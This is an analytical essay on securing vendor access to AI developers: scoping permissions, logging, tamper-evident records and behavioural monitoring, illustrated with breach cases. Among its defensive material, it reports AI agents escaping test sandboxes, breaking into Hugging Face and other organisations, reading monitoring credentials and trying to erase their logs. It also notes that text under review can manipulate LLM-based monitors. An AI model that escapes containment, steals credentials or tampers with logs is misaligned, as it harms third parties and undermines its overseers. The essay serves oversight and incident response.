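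Bauer and colleagues interviewed thirteen people who managed access to buildings or files at five organisations. Exceptions gave these administrators particular trouble. One of them, called Ralf in the study, disliked exceptions because it was hard to remember that they existed. When two colleagues wanted a folder that the rest of their department couldn't see, he would create it once but told them he didn't want to do it five times. Ralf and three others tried to ban exceptions. A forgotten exception works just like a permanent permission, but it isn't in anyone's job description.

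Emergency access can become routine in a similar way. Another administrator, Kevin, put a keypad on every laboratory door, with a code he could read out over the phone when someone was locked out at night. He had given the code to many maintenance and security people. Each time, he planned to change it the next day, which works only if he remembers.

Hospitals use break-glass access, which lets a user override a refusal after acknowledging that someone will review the override. A reviewer can ask about every case if there are three a year, but at thirty a week the reviews become a formality. A user whose override succeeds also doesn't make the complaint that might have led someone to correct the ordinary scope, so overrides become more frequent.

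### When the vendor manages the people

Bauer and colleagues found that the person who notices a permission is no longer needed is usually not the person who removes it. Policy makers, such as the head of a laboratory, know who should have access but often can't see or change the settings. Policy implementers can change the settings but depend on others to tell them when. Six interviewees described staff changes that nobody had reported to them. One interviewee, Ralf, complained that when he closed a departed employee's account, the department would object because it had already given the account to a replacement.

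Sending out lists of who had access for review was of limited help. David, who ran door access for a whole organisation, sent every policy maker a list each month. The two recipients who were also in the study checked their lists only once or twice a year, and occasionally found people who shouldn't have had access.

Eight of the eleven interviews concerned doors and keys rather than files, and none of the organisations was a for-profit company. Still, the same split is likely to be worse between a developer and a vendor. The vendor's manager knows when a tester quits, but only the developer's administrator, who has never met the tester, can close the account. The vendor also has a mild reason not to report the departure, since a spare working account lets a replacement start the same day.

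Attackers have used old accounts. Bauer and colleagues cite a study of 49 insider attacks in which 59% of the insiders were former employees and 43% still had authorised access when they attacked.

### Okta and Sitel, 2022

Okta sells software that companies use to manage employee logins, and in 2022 it paid an outside firm, Sitel, to handle some customer support. According to Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022), its security team first received an alert on 20 January, about an attempt to add a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account. The attempt failed, and Okta reset the account and notified Sitel. The next day Lapsus$, the group that later attacked Mercor, controlled a Sitel engineer's workstation for 25 minutes. The intruders opened two Okta customers' accounts in a support tool called SuperUser, according to The Record's *Okta says two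 customers breached during January security incident*.

Despite its name, the tool had limits. In its first account of the incident, Okta (2022) stated that Sitel's engineers could not create or delete users, download customer databases or reach Okta's source code. Computer Weekly reported that the intruders had not changed any configurations, reset any passwords or managed to impersonate a support agent. This was a mild outcome for a company whose product controls the logins of thousands of other companies.

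It is harder to judge how much the tool's scope limited the damage. The tool's limits would have applied however long the intruders stayed, and they probably prevented the worst outcomes. But the intruders had only 25 minutes, and with a whole day they might have opened many more than two customers' accounts. They also viewed some information in Slack and Jira, two office programs, because restricting the support tool did not limit what else the engineer could see. Most of these findings come from Okta, which had customers to reassure, although it commissioned an outside firm to write a forensic report.

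Okta's figure of at most 366 customers affected by the incident, about 2.5% of the total, is the number whose accounts Sitel engineers opened during the five days when the intruders had access to Sitel's systems. Okta (2022) reported when it closed the investigation that it had checked more than 125,000 log entries to find those accounts. The engineers may have been able to open many more. A rule that let them open only the accounts of customers who had asked for help would have kept the number they could open close to the number they actually opened.

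Okta ended its relationship with Sitel and, according to Tech Newsday's *Okta now manages devices of third parties accessing its customer support tools* (2022), began to manage the devices that outside firms use to reach its support tools. Of the five fields of a permission, Okta had controlled the action field well and now tightened the condition field.

### Opexus, 2025

The contrasting case involves twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who worked for a US government contractor. The Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* calls the employer Company-1 and says it supplied software and services to more than 45 federal agencies. CyberScoop identified it as Opexus.

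Opexus dismissed both brothers on a video call on 18 February 2025. According to Information Age's *Double trouble*, it disabled Sohaib's access during the call but left Muneeb's working, and Muneeb spent the next 56 minutes issuing commands. The Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested Conspiring Destroy Government Databases* alleges that he deleted about 96 databases of government information after the brothers issued commands to stop anyone else from modifying them. Inquisitr's *Man Convicted of Wiping 96 Government Databases After Being Fired* (2026), relaying a later release from the department, says the deletions took several hours. Sims's *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* reported that Muneeb also took 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and tax information on more than 450 people.

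In May 2026 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and of trafficking in passwords. Muneeb signed a plea deal but has since tried to withdraw it, so the details of what he did still call for some caution.

Faster revocation of the forgotten account would have prevented the deletions, and most coverage focused on that failure, but the account's scope determined how much could be destroyed. If the prosecutors' version is right, a single employee could lock and delete dozens of databases belonging to different agencies without a second person's approval. Public reports don't list the tasks in his job, so outsiders can't calculate exactly how much of his access was unnecessary. But deleting a live government database is a rare and powerful action that suits just-in-time access, and it is hard to think of a job that requires standing permission to do it 96 times in a day.

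Muneeb's access also extended to the system logs. Prosecutors say that one minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, he asked an AI tool how to clear them, according to Axios' *Virginia brothers arrested for allegedly tampering with government databases* (2025). Information Age reports that he destroyed some logs.

Revoking the brothers' access when they lost their jobs would not have prevented an earlier episode. On 1 February, while both were still employed, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint through the EEOC's public website, which their employer hosted. Sohaib looked it up in the database, where it was stored in plain text, and Muneeb used it to get into the person's email. Sohaib may well have needed to query that database for his work, but his permission covered all of it, including complainants' passwords, which he can't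 have needed to read.

The cases also differ in who set the scope. Okta owned the support tool, so it could decide what Sitel's engineers were able to do. The agencies had put their data on Opexus's servers, so they had to rely on Opexus to set suitable limits on its own staff. An AI developer is in Okta's position when a vendor uses a model through the developer's endpoint. It is in the agencies' position when it sends a labelling firm a copy of its data.

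### Measuring the excess

Good measurements of excess privilege are scarce. In the most striking one, a 2023 Microsoft report cited by Orca Security found that workload identities, which are accounts for programs, used less than 5% of their permissions. Both companies sell cloud security tools, so they have a commercial interest in the finding.

The finding is plausible, but it's weaker evidence of danger than it looks. Cloud policies often grant permissions in bulk. In Orca's example, an account received permission for every possible action on a storage service "for convenience", and one such line in a policy can add dozens of unused permissions to the count. Some unused permissions may also be necessary, such as those of an engineer who restores backups only twice a year. The figure also describes programs rather than people, and no AI developer appears to have published a comparable one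 for its vendors' staff.

### Deriving a scope from past use

If people can't say what access they need, a log of their past requests might show it. Policy mining uses a program to derive access rules from such a log. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) presents an algorithm for organisations that have no written policy, for instance because the rules are embedded in a program's code. The algorithm needs a log of who did what to which resource and a table of facts about the people and resources, such as which project each engineer and server belongs to.

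The simplest miner would allow exactly the requests in the log. An attribute-based miner looks for rules that each cover many requests. It starts from one entry, say that Ana restarted server 3, and looks for facts that connect Ana to the server, such as a shared project. It then drafts a candidate rule from these facts, "engineers may restart servers in their own project", and counts how many other entries the rule would cover. It keeps the candidate that covers the most remaining entries, sets those entries aside and repeats until none are left.

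Rules mined from logs inevitably allow some requests that nobody has made. The 2014 paper calls these extra permissions over-assignments and argues that a miner should be free to include them, because a log is an incomplete record of what people are entitled to do.

A small example shows what is at stake. A vendor has eight engineers looking after ten servers, which makes 80 possible pairs of engineer and server. In the first month, the log shows restarts for 20 of the pairs. Over the whole contract the engineers will need 32 pairs, including those 20, but nobody knows this yet. The miner could produce any of these rules:

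| Rule | Pairs allowed | Needed but refused | Allowed but not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pairs in the log | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Any engineer, any server in the project | 80 | 0 | 48 |
| Each engineer, the servers assigned to their shift | 40 | 2 | 10 |

The first rule follows the log exactly and will interrupt legitimate work twelve times. The second never interrupts anyone, but 60% of what it allows is excess. The third is much better than either, but the miner can find it only if someone has recorded the shifts, and nobody can tell from the log alone that it is the best of the three.

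Mining a policy from a longer log makes it less likely to omit permissions an engineer needs, but more likely to include ones they no longer need. Suppose an engineer has to restore a backup every 90 days on average, at unpredictable times. The chance that a log covering T days contains no restore is e^(−T/90). For a 30-day log that is 72%, so the mined policy would probably block the next restore, quite possibly during a crisis. For a 360-day log it is 2%. But if the engineer also starts a new project every month, each needing four new permissions, the 30-day log adds four permissions from finished projects and the 360-day log adds 48. The miner can't distinguish a rare duty from one that has ended, because both appear as a few old entries.

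*The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019) tested policy miners on very sparse logs, which held barely 7% of all possible requests. The attribute-based policies correctly authorised at least 40% of future requests in every case, and 80% in some. The paper presents miners as aids to human administrators, not replacements, and counts this result as work saved. That is fair if an administrator handles the remaining requests. If the developer installed the mined policy with no administrator to do this, it could refuse up to 60% of legitimate requests.

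Better methods can reduce both over-privilege and under-privilege. Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, used 4.7 million log events from Amazon's cloud and reported less of both than with a role-based approach. Their earlier paper, *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (2018), however, described such policies as always imperfect, a compromise between the risk of granting too much and the effort of correcting grants that are too small. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) repeats an older conclusion that no mining algorithm produces a completely accurate policy, so people have to revise the result.

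Vendor access makes it harder to derive permissions from logs in two ways. The developer has to write the scope for a six-week contract on its first day, when there is no log yet. And a program that mines everything in the log will also include permissions that were used only for misuse. If a developer had mined the logs of the contractor accounts that reportedly used Mythos Preview for two weeks in April 2026, the resulting scope would have included access to Mythos.

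### What automation and expiry dates can fix

Defenders of least privilege can reply that most of these causes are failures of memory and attention, which software is good at correcting. Tools now compare what an account may do with what it has done. Palo Alto Networks' *Achieve the principle of least privilege access*, which gives instructions for the company's own product, describes a tool that lists unused permissions and marks each with a recommendation such as "Keep" or "Remove". *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, by D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, describes a tool that starts from the policy a customer has already written and computes the most restrictive small change that fits the account's history. Most of the team works for Amazon Web Services, which sells the cloud service in question. Starting from the customer's policy is sensible because the customer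 can then read and correct the result.

Expiring grants deal with forgetting even more directly. David, the administrator who sent out monthly lists, entered temporary staff with a start and an end date, so their access ended without anyone having to remember to remove it. He thought the system worked well, although occasionally someone forgot to tell him about a change of plan and a person who needed access was locked out. For a vendor whose contract has a known end date, this is probably the cheapest effective control available.

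The argument for expiry dates is right about forgotten accounts and finished projects, but it is less convincing where someone still has to judge whether access is needed. An expiry date makes them repeat that decision. If 40 accounts come up for renewal every quarter, a manager makes 160 decisions a year, each with the same incentive to say yes, and will probably renew nearly all of them.

The tools also provide less detail than an administrator needs to set a narrow scope. Help Net Security's *How to implement least privilege in the cloud* points out that Amazon's Access Advisor shows which services a role has used but not which files or databases. If two applications share a role, an administrator can't easily tell which of them needs a given permission, and removing it for one may break the other. The detailed logs contain more of this information, but someone has to extract it.

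Comparing granted and used permissions turns up little for testers who work through a model endpoint, because they use their main permission, sending prompts, hundreds of times a day.

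## What telemetry has to record

Investigators need to know which person sent a prompt, what it contained, which version of the model answered and why the system let the request through. A log that shows only that a tester's account sent a prompt adds little to what the developer knew when it granted the account access.

Staff or software normally monitor telemetry soon after it arrives. In an audit, someone searches old records to answer a particular question, perhaps one prompted by a news report or a tip. An audit can find something months after monitoring missed it, but both are limited to what the systems recorded.

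### The contents of one record

Suppose the hypothetical vendor's tester 17, who lives in Singapore, sends a prompt one Tuesday evening. A useful record of the request has seven parts.

| Part | Example | What investigators can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Tester 17, employed by the vendor | Whom to question |
| Action | Sent a prompt, allowed | Whether the attempt succeeded |
| Resource | Endpoint for model A | What the person reached |
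| Model version | Build 12, cyber filters off | How dangerous the answer could have been |
| Time | Tuesday of week four, 13:42:08 UTC | What happened before and after |
| Device and network | Laptop 17, home internet connection | Whether someone used the key elsewhere |
| Grant relied on | Standard tester scope, ends week six | Why the system allowed the request |

The grant is the part of the record that designers most easily forget. A tester may have both the standard scope and a temporary exception, and the record should show which one allowed a request. If the system answered a request that no grant covers, the grant field will be blank, and investigators can see that the access rules have a gap. A record of the grant would help settle whether the contractor in the Mythos Preview case had a key that was not restricted to particular models.

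Telemetry also has to record refused requests. Someone guessing the addresses of unreleased models will usually guess wrong a few times before finding one, and those failures may be the only early sign of the attempt.

### What each layer can and cannot show

These seven parts come from several systems, and each of them sees only some of what happened.

The identity system, which handles logins and keys, records which account logged in, when, and with which credential, as well as failed logins and cancelled keys. It can't show what people did after logging in, or whether the person using the account was its owner.

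Network equipment records which address contacted which, when, and how much data they exchanged. Encryption normally hides the content, and everyone in an office may appear under a single address. Volume alone can still reveal a problem. In a post about outside testing, OpenAI (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days into a round of tests. AI models under test had gone beyond their permitted targets, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. But volume would not reveal an annotator copying out two pages of confidential instructions, because two pages of text are too little data to stand out from ordinary traffic.

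A managed laptop can record which programs ran and which files someone copied to a memory stick, but not whether someone photographed the screen with a phone. The developer gets these records only from laptops it manages, or from laptops the vendor manages and agrees to report on.

Application logs come from the software people work in, such as an annotation page or a customer-support tool. They describe actions in terms a manager would recognise, for example "opened customer 212's account". Okta could narrow the Sitel incident to 366 customers because its support tool kept this kind of log. But application logs include only what the programmers chose to record, and they miss requests sent straight to the model endpoint.

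The stored prompts and answers are the only layer of telemetry that distinguishes a tester doing the job from one helping a friend attack a company. Even they don't show what the person wanted or what they did with the answer afterwards.

### One misuse, reconstructed twice

In week five, a screenshot appears online showing model A explaining how to break into a particular brand of office router. The developer has no other evidence.

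In one version of the story, every tester has a personal account. An investigator searches the stored answers for a sentence from the screenshot and finds one match, the record in the table above. Its timestamp is 21:42 Singapore time, and the vendor's roster shows that tester 17's shift had ended at 18:00. The login records show that tester 17's hardware key had opened the session twelve minutes before the timestamp. The investigator then reads the account's other prompts, about 6,000 over four weeks, and finds eleven more about the same router, none connected to a report the tester filed. The developer closes the account that afternoon, and the other 39 people carry on working. The developer still has to hear tester 17's side, because a flatmate using the unlocked laptop would have left the same records.

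In the other version, the vendor has persuaded the developer to issue a single API key that five testers share and can use from any machine. The search finds the same answer at the same time, but the account is "vendor evening team" and the device entry is blank. The network address belongs to a home internet provider, which is unlikely to name its customer without a legal order. The investigator has about 30,000 prompts to read and can't tell which of them came from the same person. The investigator can't even be sure that one of the five testers was responsible, since any of them could have passed the key on. Cancelling the key stops all five from working.

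Both sets of records describe the misuse equally well. The shared key removes the link between the misuse and a person, and more storage or better analysis can only partly restore it. For instance, if two requests arrive in the same second from different cities, the investigator knows that at least two people or machines have the key, but not who they are.

### From first connection to attribution, July 2026

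In July 2026, OpenAI faced the problem of attributing an intrusion by AI agents, which are programs that use a model to act on their own. Investigators had to answer the same questions as they would about a human intruder. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it meant to keep off the internet. The agents got out through Artifactory, a server that supplies software packages, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

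In its technical report, OpenAI gives most of the dates below. The entry for 16 July comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What records or staff showed |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach outside computers through Artifactory, and an internal team notices some disallowed internet access at about this time |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a test that is misusing Artifactory, and on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
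| 5 July | After an outage, responders find an unauthorised user on Artifactory and take the server offline |
| 8 July | First successful outside connection from the rebuilt server |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
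| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity by accounts inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies match their evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI made the attribution twelve days after the first connection through the rebuilt server and nine days after the first intrusion at Hugging Face. An earlier article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, put the interval at roughly ten days because press reports dated the escape to 9 July. The interval is 55 days if counted from 26 May, although some of the May activity came from unrelated research.

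Much of the evidence existed long before anyone connected it. Investigators later dated the first file that agents wrote to Artifactory to 07:59 UTC on 20 April, three months before the attribution. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network, and nothing then linked it to Hugging Face. The link came from files that responders had saved from an outside storage account. These contained Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The companies had been in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was then making enquiries as a possible victim.

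Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential, so the credential in a log entry did not show which workload had made the request. OpenAI removed it from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. Removing a shared credential improves attribution only if individual credentials replace it, and OpenAI's list of events includes anonymous access to part of the rebuilt server on 8 July.

Hugging Face's telemetry worked better. An automated system that sorts security signals flagged the intrusion, and staff used AI to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. The records described the attack in detail but did not identify the attacker or the motive. A later Hugging Face timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), still presents the attack's purpose as the company's inference.

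The dates of OpenAI's alerts and decisions come mainly from OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined the incident independently, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the earlier alerts and the attribution. Redwood Research also says that verifying the claims in OpenAI's report was outside its task, although OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

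### What old transcripts made possible

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic generally keeps transcripts of its benchmark tests, which show what the model received, wrote and did. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 23 July the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents. In each incident, a model had reached the internet from the test environment of the vendor Irregular and broken into a real organisation's systems. The incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500.

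The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the environment was connected to the internet. Two of the three affected organisations had also noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet been able to reach the third when it published its findings. In one incident a public software registry automatically removed a malicious package after about an hour, but this did not alert Anthropic or Irregular to the open connection. The incidents were discovered in records that had existed for months before anyone checked them for this kind of problem.

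The review was fast but incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for relevant runs and later reported that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the omission in August while gathering material for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The result is reassuring, but searching transcripts is a laborious way to find out which tests used a faulty environment. If every run had carried a record of its environment and its actual network settings, Anthropic could have started with a list of those tests.

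A 90-day retention limit would have changed the result. A review starting on 23 July could have gone back only to 24 April, so it would have missed the January transcript and possibly the earliest of the others.

Keeping the full text also let Anthropic correct its own account. In July it wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. After studying the same transcripts more closely, it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. A company that keeps only a summary of an incident can't correct the summary in this way.

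### Why the records are often missing or hard to use

The organisation that needs a log often doesn't hold it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed that in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic cases, the company responsible for the harm held the main record of it. Hugging Face is a partial exception because it had a record of 17,000 events, but it could not tell from them whose agents had attacked it. A developer has the same problem when an annotator copies files from a vendor's own server, because the developer's systems don't record the copying.

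Developers may then have to rely on the vendor to tell them about an incident. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached outside organisations from Irregular's tests. OpenAI heard from Irregular on 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified the vendor. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the disclosures had a common cause, but a critic named Woodward told The Record that the post lacked dates and that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." Irregular recommends that companies agree before an incident on how to share transcripts. They would then at least not have to negotiate confidentiality while an intruder may still have access.

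Some contracts forbid the developer from keeping prompts and answers, typically because the text contains a customer's trade secrets or its clients' data. The developer can still record the account, time, model version and length of each prompt, but the investigator in the router example would then have had no stored answers to search. One compromise is to keep the text encrypted for a fixed period and require approval from both companies to open it. Evaluators have further objections to a developer reading their tests.

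Even complete logs can be hard to combine if their clocks or time zones differ. If one system records 21:42 in Singapore time and another records 13:42 in UTC, an investigator who reads the UTC time as local may place an off-duty prompt in the working afternoon. A laptop clock that runs only five seconds fast can reverse the apparent order of events, so that a file seems to have been opened after the prompt that quotes it. In the Hugging Face case, the transcripts given to the outside reviewers had no times for individual actions, so the reviewers had to estimate them.

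The same tester may also have a different identifier in each system. The login system may record an email address, the endpoint a key number and the laptop a serial number. Somebody has to keep the table that connects them. If the vendor deletes it at the end of the contract, the developer will still have the logs for key 83 but won't be able to tell who held it.

People who misuse access have a reason to alter the records, as one of the brothers in the Opexus case reportedly did. The basic defence is to copy each record at once to a separate system, where the people it describes can't change it. Linking the records together makes later changes visible. For each new record, the system computes a short fingerprint from the record's text and the previous fingerprint:

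fingerprint n = H(record n, fingerprint n − 1)

Each log record has a fingerprint computed from its text and the previous record's fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same fingerprint, so if someone edits record 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the latest fingerprint should regularly go to somebody the administrator doesn't control. This method can't detect a record that was false from the start or an action that the system never logged.

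The monitoring system itself needs protection. On 19 July the agents at OpenAI read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI also found that models tried to erase or alter their message logs, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read.

Storing records of vendor testers' work costs little. The hypothetical project produces 360,000 prompts, and at ten kilobytes for each prompt and its answer, the whole record takes up 3.6 gigabytes. Records of long automated tests can cost much more to store. If Anthropic's 481 million transcripts averaged one megabyte, they would fill 481 terabytes, and searching them would add to the cost.

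A log detailed enough to be useful is also worth stealing. Red-team records can contain the instructions that a model's safeguards are meant to withhold. Hugging Face's attack records contained live attack commands and referred to stolen credentials. When its staff tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The company instead ran an openly available model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in-house. Few people should therefore be able to read such logs, and a separate log should record what they read.

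### Federal logging rules

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-21-31 in August 2021 to try to solve some of these problems at federal agencies. It tells agencies which events to log and requires accurate, consistently formatted timestamps and details such as user names, device identifiers and network addresses. Agencies must keep most logs readily searchable for 12 months and in cheaper storage for another 18. Under that rule, Anthropic's January transcript would still have been easy to search in August.

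The memorandum ranked agencies on four levels, from EL0 ("not effective") to EL3 ("advanced"), and gave them two years to reach the top. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, published the results in December 2023. As of August 2023, only three of the 23 agencies it examined had reached EL3, three were at EL1, and 17 were still at EL0. Agencies blamed staff shortages and technical difficulties, among other things.

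An agency rated EL0 may still keep many logs, since the rating means it has not met all the requirements of the next level. The count is three years old, so it can't show how agencies are doing now, but it shows that a detailed standard and a firm deadline were not enough for most of them. The memorandum doesn't bind AI developers in their private contracts, but they could borrow its retention periods and list of fields.

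### A contractual right to later review

A commentary in the trade publication SC Media proposes that testing contracts provide for later review. An evaluator might discover, for example, three months after a test, that it had set up the environment wrongly. Most contracts require notice only if something went wrong in the customer's own project, so a customer whose tests ran in the same environment might never hear about the error.

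Under the proposal, the evaluator would keep a dated record of every run. The record would identify the version of the test environment, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets, and the model and its safeguard settings. It would also show whether the run shared systems with other customers and where the evaluator had stored the evidence. Anthropic wrongly told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, so a record of network access copied from those prompts would have repeated the mistake.

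The evaluator would also have to notify customers of any serious defect in an environment they had used, even one found during someone else's test. The notice would list the affected runs and dates, the control that failed, any outside network activity, and the evidence still to be checked. Customers could then require the evaluator to check all their past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result.

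This would let a large developer request a list instead of searching millions of transcripts. The commentary argues that smaller customers would gain more, because they lack the close relationships that leading AI companies use to get answers. It also predicts that the clause would push evaluators to keep good records from the start, since they would know a customer could ask.

The proposal's weak point is that the evaluator would be reporting on its own mistake and has a reason to keep the list of affected runs short. A developer could ask for the raw logs, but these may include other customers' secrets. An independent auditor who sees everything and reports only the relevant runs would be a better check, but would cost more. The proposal also sets no retention period, so the logs could expire before anyone uses the right to have old runs checked.

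The proposal deals with faulty environments, so its run record has no field for the people involved. To cover misuse by a vendor's staff, each record would also need the named accounts that started the run, changed its settings or read its results. A developer that learns of a dishonest tester could then ask for every run that the tester started, changed or read. Before anything goes wrong, the developer can easily check whether the vendor is able to answer by picking a run from several months ago and asking who had access to it.

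## How behavioural monitoring detects misuse, and how well

When behavioural monitoring finds signs of misuse in the telemetry, it produces an alert, which is an event or account flagged for a person to review. The hypothetical vendor's 40 testers send about 12,000 prompts a day, so a program has to select the few that a person will review.

In a 1980 report, James Anderson suggested looking for accounts used at unusual times, unusually often, with unusual amounts of data, or on programs and files the owner doesn't normally touch (quoted in Axelsson, 1999, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*). Modern systems still look for much the same signs. They differ mainly in how they decide what is unusual, and this determines which kinds of misuse they catch.

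### What each method catches

A fixed rule flags conduct defined in advance as wrong. For example, a developer might flag any key used on an unmanaged laptop, or any login after a contract has ended. These rules produce few false alerts, and a reviewer can see immediately why an alert appeared. They work better when the scope of access is narrow, because more of the actions involved in misuse then break a rule.

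A rule can detect misuse only if somebody has thought of that misuse first. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), which describes Google's own monitoring system, argues that attackers' methods and a company's systems change too fast for anyone to keep rules up to date everywhere. A program trained on past incidents has the same weakness, because it learns to recognise incidents like the old ones.

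A volume threshold flags anyone whose activity exceeds a set limit, such as 400 prompts in a day. It suits detecting bulk copying and resale, which are only worth doing at volume. But by the time the count passes the threshold, the thief has most of the material. A thief who wants a single design document also won't trigger the flag.

Using one threshold for everybody also ignores differences between people. Suppose the threshold is 400 prompts a day, and tester A normally sends 100 while tester B normally sends 390. If A lends her key to a friend and her count rises to 350, the monitor won't flag it, but it will flag B on any busy day even though B has done nothing wrong.

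A baseline, the pattern of normal activity against which a system judges new activity, avoids this problem. A's 350 prompts stand out because they are three and a half times A's usual number, while B's 410 do not stand out against B's own baseline. However, a personal baseline needs a history, and a tester on a six-week contract has none on the first day. If the tester misuses the model from the start, the misuse becomes part of the baseline.

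A patient person can also shift their own baseline gradually. Axelsson warns in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the journal version of his paper, that an attacker can train a system that learns from behaviour to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary. A tester who sends five more private prompts each day than the day before will be sending 150 a day after 30 days, although no day looks very different from the last.

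Comparing the tester with the other 39 would reveal that gradual change, because their numbers haven't changed. A peer baseline also works from the first week. It can raise false alarms when people in the same group do different jobs. The two team leads, for instance, read everyone's reports, so they would look unusual beside testers who read only their own. It also fails if most of the group is misusing access in the same way.

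None of these methods requires reading what people write, but a language model can read it. The developer gives the model a tester's prompts and a description of the assigned work and asks whether they match. This check might reveal that a tester keeps returning to one brand of office router for no project-related reason, which a count of prompts would not show. Claude reviewed Anthropic's old transcripts in a similar way, but to find internet access by models rather than misuse by staff.

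Review by a language model costs more per record than a rule, and the result can depend on the wording of the instructions. This method is also uniquely open to manipulation because the person under review wrote the text that the model reads. They can disguise a request as project work or add a sentence meant to mislead the model.

A decoy is a file, key or account that exists only to attract misuse. No legitimate task touches it, so almost any use of it is worth investigating. A developer could leave a dummy API key in a vendor's shared folder and receive an alert when somebody tries it. It could also set up an endpoint for a model that doesn't exist, at an address that follows its usual naming pattern. Someone guessing the addresses of unreleased models, as the group that reportedly reached Mythos Preview did, could easily try the decoy before finding a real one.

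Decoys produce some false alerts. A backup program may open every file in a folder, and a conscientious tester may try a stray key to find out whether it is worth reporting. Security testers will probably set off more decoys than most people because exploring is part of their job. The bigger limitation is that decoys reveal only people who go looking for things, so they will miss a tester who misuses the one model they are authorised to use.

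### Why most alerts are false

Researchers usually describe a detector by its recall, the share of real misuse it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless events or accounts it flags. A reviewer who wants to know how likely an alert is to be real needs a third figure, precision, which is the share of alerts that are real misuse. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common misuse is among everything the detector examines.

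The relationship follows from counting. Suppose a developer monitors N worker-days, a worker-day being everything one person does in a day, and a share p of them contain misuse. Then N × p days contain misuse, and the detector flags recall × N × p of those. The other N × (1 − p) days are harmless, and the detector flags false positive rate × N × (1 − p) of those. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts makes N cancel out:

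precision = recall × p / (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

For example, 2,000 vendor staff working 250 days a year produce 500,000 worker-days. If five of those days contain misuse (p = 0.00001), a detector with 80% recall finds four. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 5,000 harmless days, so a reviewer would work through about 1,250 false alerts for each real one.

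| False positive rate | False alerts | True alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 4 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 4 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 50 | 4 | 7.4% |
| 0.001% | 5 | 4 | 44% |

Better recall would raise precision only slightly. If the detector with the 1% false positive rate caught all five days of misuse, its precision would rise from 0.08% to 0.1%.

Axelsson made this argument using an imagined small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and he expected that nobody would then care when the alarm went off. He assumed the numbers of records and intrusions, but the conclusion holds even if they change substantially.

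Axelsson also looked for evidence on how many false alarms people will tolerate. He found no experiments in computer security, so he turned to research on operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators no longer trust an alarm once half of its warnings are false. Every row of the table fails that standard, although the last one comes close.

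Published results often hide the problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, objects to using accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector labels correctly, as a measure. In the example of 500,000 worker-days, a program that never raised an alert would be right about 499,995 of them, so its accuracy would be 99.999% even though it would detect no misuse. Erbacher also found that researchers use the term "false alarm rate" for several different formulas. Some divide false alerts by all alerts, which would change the 1% in the table's top row to 99.9%.

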